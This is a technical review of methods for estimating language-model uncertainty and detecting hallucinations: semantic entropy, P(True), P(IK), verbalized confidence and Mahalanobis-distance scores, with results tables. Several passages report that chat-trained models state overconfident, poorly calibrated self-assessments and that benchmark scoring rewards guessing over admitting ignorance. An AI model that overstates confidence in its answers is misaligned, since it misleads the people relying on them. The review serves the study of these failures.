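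Lexical similarity is an older measure that needs no NLI model. It is the average word overlap, usually ROUGE-L, over all pairs of samples, and low overlap means high uncertainty. If all seven Helsinki answers were just "Helsinki", the average over the ten samples would be 0.49. If four were "Helsinki", two "In Helsinki" and one "It was Helsinki", it would drop to 0.36, although each city would appear as often as before. Word overlap can also be misleadingly high, since "It was Helsinki" and "It was not Helsinki" share three of their four distinct words but contradict each other.

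### The first experiments

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, a family of open models, in sizes from 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. The questions were about 8,000 each from TriviaQA, where the model has to answer from memory, and CoQA, where it has a passage to read. They drew ten samples per question and counted an answer as right if its ROUGE-L overlap with the reference exceeded 0.3. For the largest model they found:

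| | TriviaQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Answers correct | 50.6% | 82.3% |
| AUROC, semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| AUROC, length-normalized entropy | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| AUROC, number of semantic sets | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Average number of sets, right answers | 1.89 | 1.27 |
| Average number of sets, wrong answers | 3.89 | 1.77 |

Semantic entropy also beat lexical similarity and P(True), which relies on the model's assessment of its own answer. When the model answered incorrectly, its sampled answers had more distinct meanings, consistent with the assumption behind the method. However, the gain over length-normalized entropy was only 0.01 to 0.03. The reference answers in TriviaQA are mostly single words or very short phrases, so grouping answers by meaning removes little variation in wording.

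The results also depended on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the samples are. At low temperatures the model seldom gives anything but its most likely answer, while at high temperatures its answers are more varied but worse. AUROC was highest at an intermediate temperature of 0.5. At high temperatures on CoQA, length-normalized entropy did better than semantic entropy.

Lin, Trivedi and Sun drew 20 samples per question from OPT, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and GPT-3.5, and added Natural Questions, a harder set of questions from Google users. GPT-3.5 also graded the answers. Like PRR, their score was based on rejecting the most uncertain questions first. For LLaMA on TriviaQA, their figures imply that the degree score obtained 93 per cent of the best possible gain, lexical similarity 74 per cent and semantic entropy 70 per cent. Rejecting half of the questions by degree score raised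 accuracy from 62 to about 90 per cent. For LLaMA 2 on the same questions, semantic entropy did better than the degree score, with 88 per cent compared with 83. How similarity between answers was measured mattered more than whether the score used degree, eigenvalues or eccentricity. Entailment was the best measure of similarity. Absence of contradiction was weaker, because irrelevant answers may not contradict one another.

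### The *Nature* study

Farquhar and colleagues ran a larger test aimed at what they call confabulations, wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random seed. They used six chat or instruction-tuned models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and 400 test questions from each of five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google queries and elementary arithmetic. The models answered in full sentences without a supporting passage. GPT-3.5 judged entailment between ten samples, and GPT-4 graded a separate low-temperature answer from each model.

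| Measure | AUROC, averaged over 30 combinations of model and dataset |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on hidden states | 0.687 |

The lead over length-normalized entropy is 0.10, several times larger than in the 2023 experiment. Full sentences probably explain part of the difference, because they allow far more variation in wording. The baseline may also be somewhat weak, because dividing by length lowered the AUROC of single answers in experiments by Aichberger and colleagues.

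The classifier did even worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions. Semantic entropy doesn't need this training, which is an advantage on unfamiliar questions. Farquhar and colleagues also argue that confabulations must be a main category of error, because a measure designed to detect only confabulations outperformed a classifier that could have learned to detect every kind of error. This inference is not very secure, because the classifier was a simple logistic regression with 400 training examples per dataset and may have performed worse because it was weak.

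They also applied the discrete variant to longer texts. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 little-documented people, from which the researchers obtained 150 factual claims, 45 of them false. For each claim, a language model wrote six questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Regenerating each sentence several times would not work well, because one version might describe the person's family and the next the person's profession. The researchers computed semantic entropy over the three answers plus the original claim and averaged it over the six questions. This gave a higher AUROC than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. However, P(True) gave slightly better accuracy on the claims that remained after the most uncertain 20 per cent were rejected.

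### Later results

Later comparisons are less favourable to semantic entropy. For Vicuna on CoQA, *LM-Polygraph* reported a PRR of 0.32 for semantic entropy and 0.33 for Monte Carlo sequence entropy, which does not group answers by meaning. In translation both scored 0.32. The graph measures did worse than either on both tasks. In experiments by Aichberger and colleagues, the probability of one greedy answer slightly outperformed the best meaning-based measure on average. *BEACON* (2026), which combines many signals to detect false statements, found that semantic entropy was the strongest single signal, but on its own it had an AUROC of only 0.595.

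These results do not directly contradict the 2024 figures, because the models, questions and grading differ. But they suggest that 0.79 is more likely to reflect a favourable setting than a typical one.

Researchers have modified almost every step of the method. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) lists variants that adjust the token probabilities before sampling, or that turn the groups into multiple-choice options and have the model choose one. It also cites a finding that the usual estimates of semantic entropy are too low. One reason is that a small sample can miss rare meanings. In the Olympics example, ten samples have a 35 per cent chance of missing Oslo, and the discrete estimate is on average about 0.1 nats below the true value of 0.80. Kernel language entropy, which Xia and colleagues describe, accounts for how far apart the groups are in meaning, so two related answers give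 less uncertainty than two unrelated ones.

### Errors of the inference model

The NLI model's mistakes can raise or lower the semantic entropy. In the example, failing to match "It was Helsinki" with the other two wordings would raise it from 0.80 to 1.09, while wrongly grouping Stockholm with Oslo would lower it to 0.61.

Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 judgements by hand for each dataset and found about 93 per cent correct on TriviaQA and 95 per cent on CoQA. At a temperature of 1.5, where many answers were nonsensical strings of words from the passage, only 61 of 100 judgements were correct. To save time, the program compares each new answer with only one member of each group, which is safe only if two answers judged equivalent to a third are also judged equivalent to each other. Errors can break this rule and make the groups depend on the order of the answers.

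Whether two answers mean the same thing can depend on what the user wanted to know, so no rule suits every question. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The year doesn't entail the exact date, so the program put the answers in separate groups and treated a correct answer as a probable confabulation. Farquhar and colleagues loosened the rule for the biographies, requiring entailment in only one direction as long as neither answer contradicted the other.

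Exact string matching sometimes works better than an NLI model for grouping answers. *Anchor and Check* (2026) replaced exact matching with a small NLI model on short answers from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, and the AUROC of every agreement-based measure fell by 1.1 to 2.6 points. Of 200 merged pairs, 8 per cent clearly should not have been merged. The result applies to one small NLI model, but it suggests that grouping by meaning can make these measures worse when answers are so short that their wording hardly varies.

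Program code is a more extreme case. *Functional Entropy* (2026) found that NLI models put all the sampled programs into a single group for more than 80 per cent of Python and SQL tasks, so semantic entropy was zero for most tasks and predicted errors little better than chance. Grouping the programs by what they do, while keeping the same entropy formula, better separated correct code from incorrect code.

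### What the family captures and where it fails

Semantic-consistency measures can detect an error only if the model's answers vary. If a model answers "Stockholm" ten times out of ten, each measure takes its value for complete certainty: semantic entropy and the degree score are 0, and the number of semantic sets and lexical similarity are 1. Farquhar and colleagues do not aim to detect such consistent errors, which include misconceptions learned from training data, but these errors still count against semantic entropy in their AUROC.

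*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that when LLaMA3-8B-Instruct answered SQuAD questions ten times each, all ten outputs were identical for about 12 per cent of its hallucinations. The share would be higher if it included outputs with the same meaning in different words. At 12 per cent, the AUROC of semantic entropy could not exceed 0.94 even if the measure worked perfectly on all other answers, because these errors at best tie with consistent right answers. If the share is similar for other models, most of the gap between 0.79 and 1 must come from other cases, such as wrong answers that vary only a little and right answers that vary a lot.

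Agreement among ten samples is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a model gives a wrong meaning a probability of 0.8, all ten samples will agree on it about 11 per cent of the time. More samples would reveal the model's uncertainty in that case, but not if the probability is 0.999. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) notes that token probabilities can in principle catch a consistent error if the model still gives its output a low probability. The fine-tuning study instead trains the model to vary its answers more when it is uncertain, while other researchers look for disagreement between different models.

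Sources disagree on which kind of uncertainty semantic entropy measures. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) derives it as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues write that it detects errors caused by a lack of knowledge, which is a source of epistemic uncertainty. *Semantic Energy* (2025) argues that it fails to capture epistemic uncertainty, because it can be zero both when the model knows the answer and when it repeats a false one.

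The aleatoric label follows from the entropy formula, which counts all of a single model's entropy as aleatoric. But the spread of answers over Helsinki, Stockholm and Oslo comes from missing knowledge, which makes it epistemic, so the objection in *Semantic Energy* is too broad. Semantic entropy detects missing knowledge when the model guesses differently each time, but not when it always makes the same guess.

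High semantic entropy is ambiguous too, because a question with several right answers also produces several groups. Lin, Trivedi and Sun give the example of asking when the Philadelphia Eagles had last won the Super Bowl, as of 2023. Both 2017 and 2018 are defensible, since the game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season. They add that if all the questions in a set are about equally open-ended, ranking them by total uncertainty should still rank them by epistemic uncertainty. This helps explain why the method works on trivia, where most questions have one right answer. There is less reason to expect it to work on a mixture of factual and open-ended questions.

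### Cost and access

Sampling ten answers takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating one. Comparing them adds at most 90 runs of the NLI model, two for each of the 45 pairs. Kuhn and colleagues used an NLI model with 1.5 billion parameters and report that comparing a pair took less time than generating a single token with the main model. Xia and colleagues also find that the amount of computation depends mainly on the number of sampled answers. This no longer holds if a large language model judges entailment, as in the main experiments of Farquhar and colleagues. *HEDGE* (2025), a study of models that answer questions about images, describes another way to group answers, in which a small encoder turns each answer into a vector and the program compares the vectors. This takes less computation because the encoder runs once per answer rather than once per pair.

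Fewer samples may be enough. Lin, Trivedi and Sun obtained much of the benefit with three samples, and in *Anchor and Check* semantic entropy did no better with ten than with five. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) describes semantic entropy probes, which avoid sampling altogether by estimating semantic entropy from the model's hidden states in a single run. The probes need access to those hidden states, which closed services don't normally give.

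Most of the other measures need only text:

| Measure | What it needs besides the sampled text | Separate score for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Token probabilities and an NLI model | No |
| Discrete semantic entropy | An NLI model | No |
| Number of semantic sets | An NLI model | No |
| Eigenvalue score | Pairwise similarities | No |
| Degree score | Pairwise similarities | Yes |
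| Eccentricity | Pairwise similarities | Yes |
| Lexical similarity | Nothing | No |

The pairwise similarities can come from an NLI model or from word overlap, and the user can run either without access to the model that wrote the answers. All the measures in the table therefore work on closed models, except that the original form of semantic entropy needs token probabilities, which some services withhold. The service must still allow random sampling, because at a temperature of 0 the model returns the same answer every time and every question looks equally certain.

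## P(True) and the experiments on whether models know what they know

Semantic-consistency measures compare several samples, so they miss an error that the model repeats in every one. P(True) needs only one finished answer. A program shows the model the question and its own answer, asks whether the answer is true, and uses the probability the model gives to "true" as a confidence score. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, introduced this method and a trained score called P(IK), for "I know". The experiments are dated, since they predate ChatGPT and mostly used models without chat training, but later studies still use the paper's prompt.

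### How the three kinds of self-assessment work

For the Olympics question, the P(True) prompt reads:

```
Question: Which city hosted the 1952 Summer Olympics?
Proposed Answer: Helsinki
Is the proposed answer:
 (A) True
 (B) False
The proposed answer is:
```

The program reads the model's probabilities for the next token and usually rescales the two options so that they add up to 1:

P(True) = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

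If "A" has probability 0.60 and "B" 0.20, with the rest on other tokens, P(True) is 0.75 and the uncertainty is 0.25. The scores of different answers don't have to add up to 1, so all three wordings of "Helsinki" can score close to 1.

In a variant, the model evaluates one of five sampled answers, with all five listed in the prompt as "brainstormed ideas". This lets it compare that answer with the alternatives and use how often each one occurs, which is the information that semantic entropy uses.

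P(IK) is a prediction the model makes from the question alone. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each training question and graded them. If 20 were right, they added the question to the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the whole model with an extra output that gives a probability after the last token of the question. In the Olympics example, the ideal P(IK) is 0.70, whichever city the model then names, while the ideal P(True) is 1 for Helsinki and 0 for Stockholm. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, also distinguish scores for a question with its answer from scores for a question alone. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) instead uses the name P(IK) for the share of right answers among 20 samples, with no trained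 prediction.

Verbalized confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes to express its confidence in an answer, such as "80%" or "very high". It doesn't require token probabilities, so it works with closed services that don't provide them.

| Score | What it rates | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | One answer | Probabilities of the "true" and "false" tokens |
| P(IK) | The question, before any answer | Graded samples and fine-tuning |
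| Verbalized confidence | Usually one answer | Text only |

### The 2022 experiments

Kadavath and colleagues tested models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. The models answered trivia questions (TriviaQA), supplied the missing last word of a passage (Lambada), did arithmetic, solved school math problems (GSM8k) and wrote Python functions (HumanEval).

The largest model was well calibrated when judging whether answers from existing multiple-choice tests were right, apart from some overconfidence near 0 and 1. It had more difficulty judging its own answers. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 0.5. With 20 examples it became reasonably calibrated, though its AUROC improved much less. The examples came from the same dataset as the test questions, so this result covers only in-distribution questions.

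P(True) improved with model size in almost every case. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than answers in general, and this gap also grew with size. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them. They also had models of each size judge answers from models of every other size. Larger models were better judges, but every judge found answers from smaller models easier to assess. When a model assesses its own answers, greater size therefore makes it a better judge but also makes its errors less obvious. In the 2022 experiments, the improvement in judging had the larger effect.

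Showing the model five samples helped considerably on the short-answer tasks and less on code and math problems.

The P(IK) experiments tested how well self-assessment carries over to unfamiliar tasks. Here AUROC is the probability that a question the model usually answers correctly has a higher P(IK) than one it usually gets wrong. For the 52-billion-parameter model:

| Test questions | Trained on TriviaQA only | Trained on trivia, Lambada, arithmetic and Python |
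|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8k | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The model trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic problems well, perhaps because long numbers make the hard ones easy to spot, but it did much worse on the other three tasks. GSM8k is out-of-distribution in both columns, and the wider training improved results on it too. The probabilities generalized less well than the rankings. On Lambada, the model trained only on trivia gave nearly every question a low P(IK).

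P(IK) might only measure how hard a question is for any model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) for two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same design but different training text. On the 650 trivia questions that only A answered correctly, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On the 826 that only B answered correctly, A's was 0.408 and B's was 0.477. Each model was more confident on the questions it got right, but only by about 0.06. The difference may be small partly because, on many of these questions, chance determined which model answered correctly. Even so, most of what P(IK) measures seems to apply to both models.

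### What chat training does to the score

Chat models go through further training that rewards responses people prefer. Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested such models and found them badly calibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests. Temperature divides the log-odds, so with two options, a temperature of 2.5 lowers a probability of 0.99 to 0.86 without changing which answer ranks higher.

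Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared newer models before and after this training. They computed P(True) for all four options of each MMLU question. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the option is correct and 0 if it is not. Lower is better for both.

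| Model | ECE, base | ECE, chat | Brier, base | Brier, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.32 |

Calibration got worse after chat training in all six models, most of all in Gemma. But the small Gemma base model's low ECE is misleading. One option in four is right, so a constant score of 0.25 would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.1875. The base model's Brier score was 0.188, which implies that its P(True) hardly distinguished right options from wrong ones. Of the chat models, only Llama 70B had a better Brier score than the constant. The other five may still rank answers usefully, since ranking doesn't depend on calibration.

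Part of the overconfidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. P(True) was on average 0.16 higher when the same answer appeared as the model's own reply than when it appeared in the user's message. Putting the answer in the user's message therefore improves calibration without retraining. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points to benchmarks as another cause of overconfidence. Most of them give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so training for high scores rewards guessing.

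### Whether the effect of scale held

In each of the three families in the table, the larger chat model was better calibrated than the smaller one, as in 2022. The evidence on ranking is less favourable. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, computed P(True) for five models on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, on MMLU, and on MedMCQA, which has medical entrance exam questions. The models answered in their own words. Each cell gives the AUROC of P(True), then the share of correct answers.

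| Model | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.71 (65%) | 0.62 (56%) | 0.64 (42%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.51 (60%) | 0.51 (60%) | 0.50 (40%) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.73 (61%) | 0.66 (48%) | 0.67 (31%) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.71 (48%) | 0.67 (38%) | 0.67 (19%) |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.57 (36%) | 0.67 (35%) | 0.65 (20%) |

Smaller models were generally less accurate, but their AUROC was not generally lower. On MMLU and MedMCQA, the model with 3 billion parameters had a slightly higher AUROC than GPT-4.1. This does not show that small models are equally good judges, because each model judged its own answers and a weak model's errors are easier to spot. The prompt also asked whether the answer was "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe", so a model could reject a correct answer for another reason. All the answers were graded by gpt-oss-120b, including its own.

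Showing the model its other answers no longer helped consistently. It raised AUROC in 7 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset and lowered it in 8.

*DECK* (2026) found lower AUROCs for stronger models. On TriviaQA, P(True) scored 0.79 for Llama-3-8B and 0.68 for GPT-4o, and the other types of measure also declined. One plausible reason is that strong models get the easy questions right, and their remaining errors are confident ones. Verbalized confidence may behave differently, since its AUROC in *SELFDOUBT* (2026) generally rose with size across reasoning models from Qwen3-4B to gpt-oss-120b.

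The claim that larger models know better what they know holds for the calibration of P(True) within a model family, but larger models are not always better at picking out their own wrong answers.

### Reasoning models

P(True) has worked poorly on some reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared P(True) with the length-normalized probability of the chosen option on multiple-choice questions. For Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.886, against 0.555 for the baseline. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, which was trained on a reasoning model's output, P(True) was worse than the baseline on both ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA, with 0.494 against 0.614 on TruthfulQA. The unnormalized probability was often a stronger baseline, so the large gain for Qwen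 is partly due to the weak baseline used.

The near-chance scores of gpt-oss-120b, also a reasoning model, fit this pattern. Phalod read the probability of "true" immediately after the prompt, which left the model no room to reason and may not suit a model trained to reason first. The low scores therefore don't necessarily mean that the model lacked the knowledge. When Kapikiran and colleagues used the same prompt to choose among four sampled answers from gpt-oss-120b, AUROC rose to between 0.57 and 0.65.

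Verbalized confidence avoids this problem because the model can reason before it gives a number. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025), models reasoned about the question, then about their confidence, and then chose one of ten ranges from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". Reasoning models' stated confidence was more accurate than that of comparable models without reasoning training. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found a consistent improvement on reasoning tasks, where reasoning can reveal a mistake in a calculation, but mixed results on factual questions, where it can't supply a missing fact. On the factual questions, small models trained to imitate reasoning were often worse calibrated than ordinary chat models. Open reasoning models also answered "I don't know" less often.

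Verbalized confidence can outperform P(True). In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), a Gemini model's verbalized confidence had an AUROC of 0.812 on questions about tables, compared with 0.507 for P(True).

The stated numbers are still unreliable as probabilities. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that the calibration error of DeepSeek and o3-mini rose almost exactly as their accuracy fell from one dataset to another. This would happen if their stated confidence hardly changed, since a model that always states 90 per cent is off by 30 points when its accuracy is 60 per cent and by 60 points when it is 30 per cent. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) tested 11 models and likewise found the most overconfidence on hard tasks, and underconfidence on the easiest ones. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang,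 2026) tested 15 frontier models on 200 unpublished questions, some of them unknowable. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models had worse Brier scores than they would have got by guessing at random and stating suitably low confidence.

### Does self-assessment track epistemic uncertainty?

P(True) need not fall when a question has several right answers. Kadavath and colleagues found that the entropy of sampled answers became a worse predictor of success on programming tasks as models grew, because larger models wrote many different correct programs. With P(True), the model evaluates each program separately, so variety among correct programs doesn't necessarily lower the score.

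A model may also recognize that a subject is unfamiliar even when it can't recall any facts about it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a case study in which the mechanism for recognizing a known entity appeared to be separate from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about it. The P(IK) experiments give more direct evidence. The 52-billion-parameter model had a P(IK) of 18 per cent when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. P(IK) rose to 78 per cent when the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. The article filled a gap in knowledge without changing the question, as the definition of epistemic uncertainty requires. Extra text alone does not explain the rise, because irrelevant hints lowered P(IK) on math problems. Incorrect hints did partly mislead the model, however.

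The main argument against P(True) is that the model judges an answer with the same knowledge it used to produce it. A model that has wrongly learned that Stockholm hosted the 1952 Games will probably also confirm it. Results on TruthfulQA, where many errors should be of this type, are mixed. Phalod found P(True) much weaker there than on science questions, and for TinyLlama its AUROC was 0.363, well below chance. But four of the five models tested by Kapikiran and colleagues had their highest AUROC on TruthfulQA, although one of the four, gpt-oss-120b, was close to chance on all three datasets. Models can evidently reject some misconceptions that they have just repeated. A low P(True) is therefore better evidence of missing knowledge than a high P(True) is of knowledge, and chat training makes high scores even weaker evidence.

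A more direct test uses questions that the model can't be expected to answer from memory. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) wrote 3,000 such questions about invented entities, events after the model's training, very obscure facts, and details missing from a supplied document. They tested 14 models with reasoning turned off and combined scores for declining or hedging, avoiding flat false statements, and stating suitable confidence when the model did answer. The combined score ranged from 0.31 to 0.81, although nearly all the models could find information that a document did contain. Models that declined or hedged more often did not reliably state better-calibrated confidence, but 14 models are too few to settle this.

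A model that declined all 3,000 questions would get a perfect score for restraint, so these scores don't show whether a model can tell what it knows from what it doesn't. Testing that requires both familiar and unfamiliar questions. The later comparison that includes P(True) does this by using real and invented subjects.

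## Density-based measures and the experiments on unfamiliar inputs

Density-based measures estimate uncertainty from a model's hidden states, the vectors of activations it computes while processing a text, rather than from the model's judgement of its own answer. They calculate how far the hidden state of a new text lies from those of a reference set of texts that a researcher has chosen as familiar. A large distance counts as high uncertainty.

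A model computes its token probabilities from its hidden states, so the hidden states contain at least as much information. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* illustrates this with a small Qwen model. The model's sampled answers to a math question gave the same wrong result, but its hidden state lay near a direction associated with uncertainty. However, a simple distance measure may not extract that information.

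### How the distance works

1. The program runs the model on the reference texts and averages the hidden states over the tokens of each text, which gives one vector per text.
2. It computes the mean *μ* of these vectors and their covariance matrix *Σ*, which records how much they vary in each dimension and how the dimensions vary together.
3. It computes the vector *h* of the new text in the same way and scores it by its Mahalanobis distance:

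MD(*h*) = (*h* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*)

Strictly speaking, this is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, but most papers on language models omit the square root, which doesn't affect the ranking.

Suppose the vectors have only two dimensions, with mean (0, 0), variances of 4 and 0.25, and no correlation. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are at an ordinary distance of 2 from the mean. The first scores 2²/4 = 1 and the second 2²/0.25 = 16, because the reference texts vary a lot in the first dimension and very little in the second. If instead both variances are 1 and the correlation is 0.8, the point (1, 1) scores 1.1 and the point (1, −1) scores 10, because the two coordinates usually rise and fall together.

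These measures are called "density-based" because the score depends on the density of a Gaussian (normal) distribution with this mean and covariance. The negative logarithm of the density at a point equals half the score plus a constant, so a high score means that few reference texts should lie near that point.

### Relative distance and robust estimation

Some texts are unusual by any standard, and a plain Mahalanobis distance doesn't separate them from texts that are unusual only for the reference set. The relative Mahalanobis distance therefore subtracts the distance to a broad background corpus, such as a large sample of web pages:

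RMD(*h*) = MD(*h*) − MD₀(*h*)

In the first example, suppose the background texts also have mean (0, 0) but a variance of 4 in both dimensions. The points (6, 0) and (0, 1.5) both have a Mahalanobis distance of 9 from the reference set. Their distances from the background are 9 and 0.56, so their relative distances are 0 and 8.44. Only the second point is typical of the background texts but unusual for the reference set.

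Robust density estimation deals with errors in the estimated covariance. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) introduced it to detect texts in which someone has swapped words to mislead a classifier. The classifiers' hidden states had 768 dimensions, and in some directions the estimated variance was only about 10⁻¹². The score divides the squared deviation in each direction by the variance, so a chance deviation of 0.001 in one of these directions adds about a million to the score.

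Their method applies kernel PCA, a non-linear technique that keeps only the directions in which the reference texts vary most. It then estimates the mean and covariance from the most tightly clustered subset of the texts, so that outliers don't distort them. The score is the Mahalanobis distance in this smaller space. It had the highest AUROC in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset, attack and model.

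### Detecting unfamiliar texts

The main early experiment on text generation is in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022). It is now mostly of historical interest. Each of its two models performed a single task, and the researchers had the training set for that task, so "unfamiliar" had a clear meaning. A general-purpose model performs many tasks, and researchers usually don't have its training set.

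The first model, PEGASUS, summarized news articles after fine-tuning on XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Ren and colleagues fitted the reference Gaussian on 10,000 XSum examples and the background Gaussian on 10,000 web documents. They then tested whether the scores could separate XSum articles from other texts. AUROC here is the probability that an unfamiliar text scores higher than a familiar one, regardless of how good the summaries are. These are the results for scores computed from the summary the model wrote:

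| Unfamiliar texts | Perplexity | Mahalanobis distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Articles from 38 other publications | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Reddit stories | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Forum conversations | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Perplexity was worse than chance on the CNN and Daily Mail articles. Averaging it over ten runs with parts of the network randomly switched off, a less compute-intensive substitute for an ensemble, raised its score only to 0.50. The distances were nearly perfect on conversations and very good on news from other publishers.

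The second model translated English into French. The relative distance of the input sentence had an AUROC of 0.96 for both sentences from the Koran and texts about information technology, but only 0.39 for legal texts, so the legal sentences generally looked more familiar than held-out sentences from the training source. They may really have been familiar, since their vocabulary overlapped heavily with the training data and the model translated them better than any other test set. The researchers had labelled them unfamiliar because they came from a different collection, but text from a different collection is not always new to a model.

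### Predicting poor outputs

Users usually care more about whether the output is good than whether the text is unfamiliar. To test output quality separately, Ren and colleagues had people rate 100 summaries from each of four datasets on a scale from 1 to 5. They compared these ratings with the uncertainty scores using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In this table, 1 would mean that quality always falls as uncertainty rises, and 0 would mean no relation.

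| Measure | XSum | CNN and Daily Mail | Reddit | Chat dialogues | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.11 | −0.06 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Relative distance | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Perplexity and relative distance combined | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.42 |

With 100 summaries per dataset, values below about 0.13 can't be reliably distinguished from zero. So on familiar articles, the relative distance gave no clear information about which summaries were poor, while perplexity gave some. On Reddit stories and chat dialogues, the reverse was true.

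The last column overstates how well the distances work within most of the datasets, because average ratings differ between datasets and a score can do well on the pooled data just by telling the datasets apart. After rescaling to a maximum of 1, summaries of BBC articles had an average rating of 0.70, and summaries of chat dialogues only 0.38. The distances also rank summaries within the two least familiar datasets, possibly because the reference Gaussian for outputs came from summaries written by people. A repetitive or irrelevant summary lies far from those, so the distance may partly detect bad writing.

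A third score shows more clearly that detecting unfamiliar inputs differs from predicting output quality. Ren and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell XSum outputs from background outputs. It was the best detector of CNN and Daily Mail articles, with an AUROC of 0.99, but its pooled correlation with quality was only 0.21, lower than that of perplexity. The classifier gave similar scores to unfamiliar news and to conversations, although the model summarized the news much better. The relative distance placed the unfamiliar news between XSum articles and conversations.

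In translation, the difference between detecting unfamiliar inputs and predicting quality was even larger. The relative distance detected sentences from the Koran almost perfectly, but among those sentences its correlation with quality was −0.07, so it tended very slightly to rank worse translations higher. Perplexity detected these sentences much less well, with an AUROC of 0.66, but its correlation with quality was 0.22.

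Combining the two kinds of score worked best overall. Ren and colleagues converted each score to a percentile rank and added the ranks. Compared with perplexity alone, this raised the pooled correlation from 0.30 to 0.42 in summarization and from 0.29 to 0.36 in translation. They suggest this works because perplexity estimates aleatoric uncertainty and distance estimates epistemic uncertainty. The improvement shows that the scores carry different information, but it would also occur if neither score matched its label.

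### One Gaussian for many kinds of text

In *RAINPROOF*, Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) object that a single Gaussian poorly describes the texts a language model handles. In classification, researchers can fit a separate Gaussian to each class, but text generation has no obvious classes. Darrin and colleagues plotted the hidden states of translation models in two dimensions and saw several clusters.

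Suppose that, in one dimension, half of the reference texts lie around −3 and half around 3, each group with a variance of 1. The overall mean is 0 and the overall variance is 10. A new text at 0 resembles neither group but gets the lowest possible score, 0, while a typical text at 3 gets 0.9.

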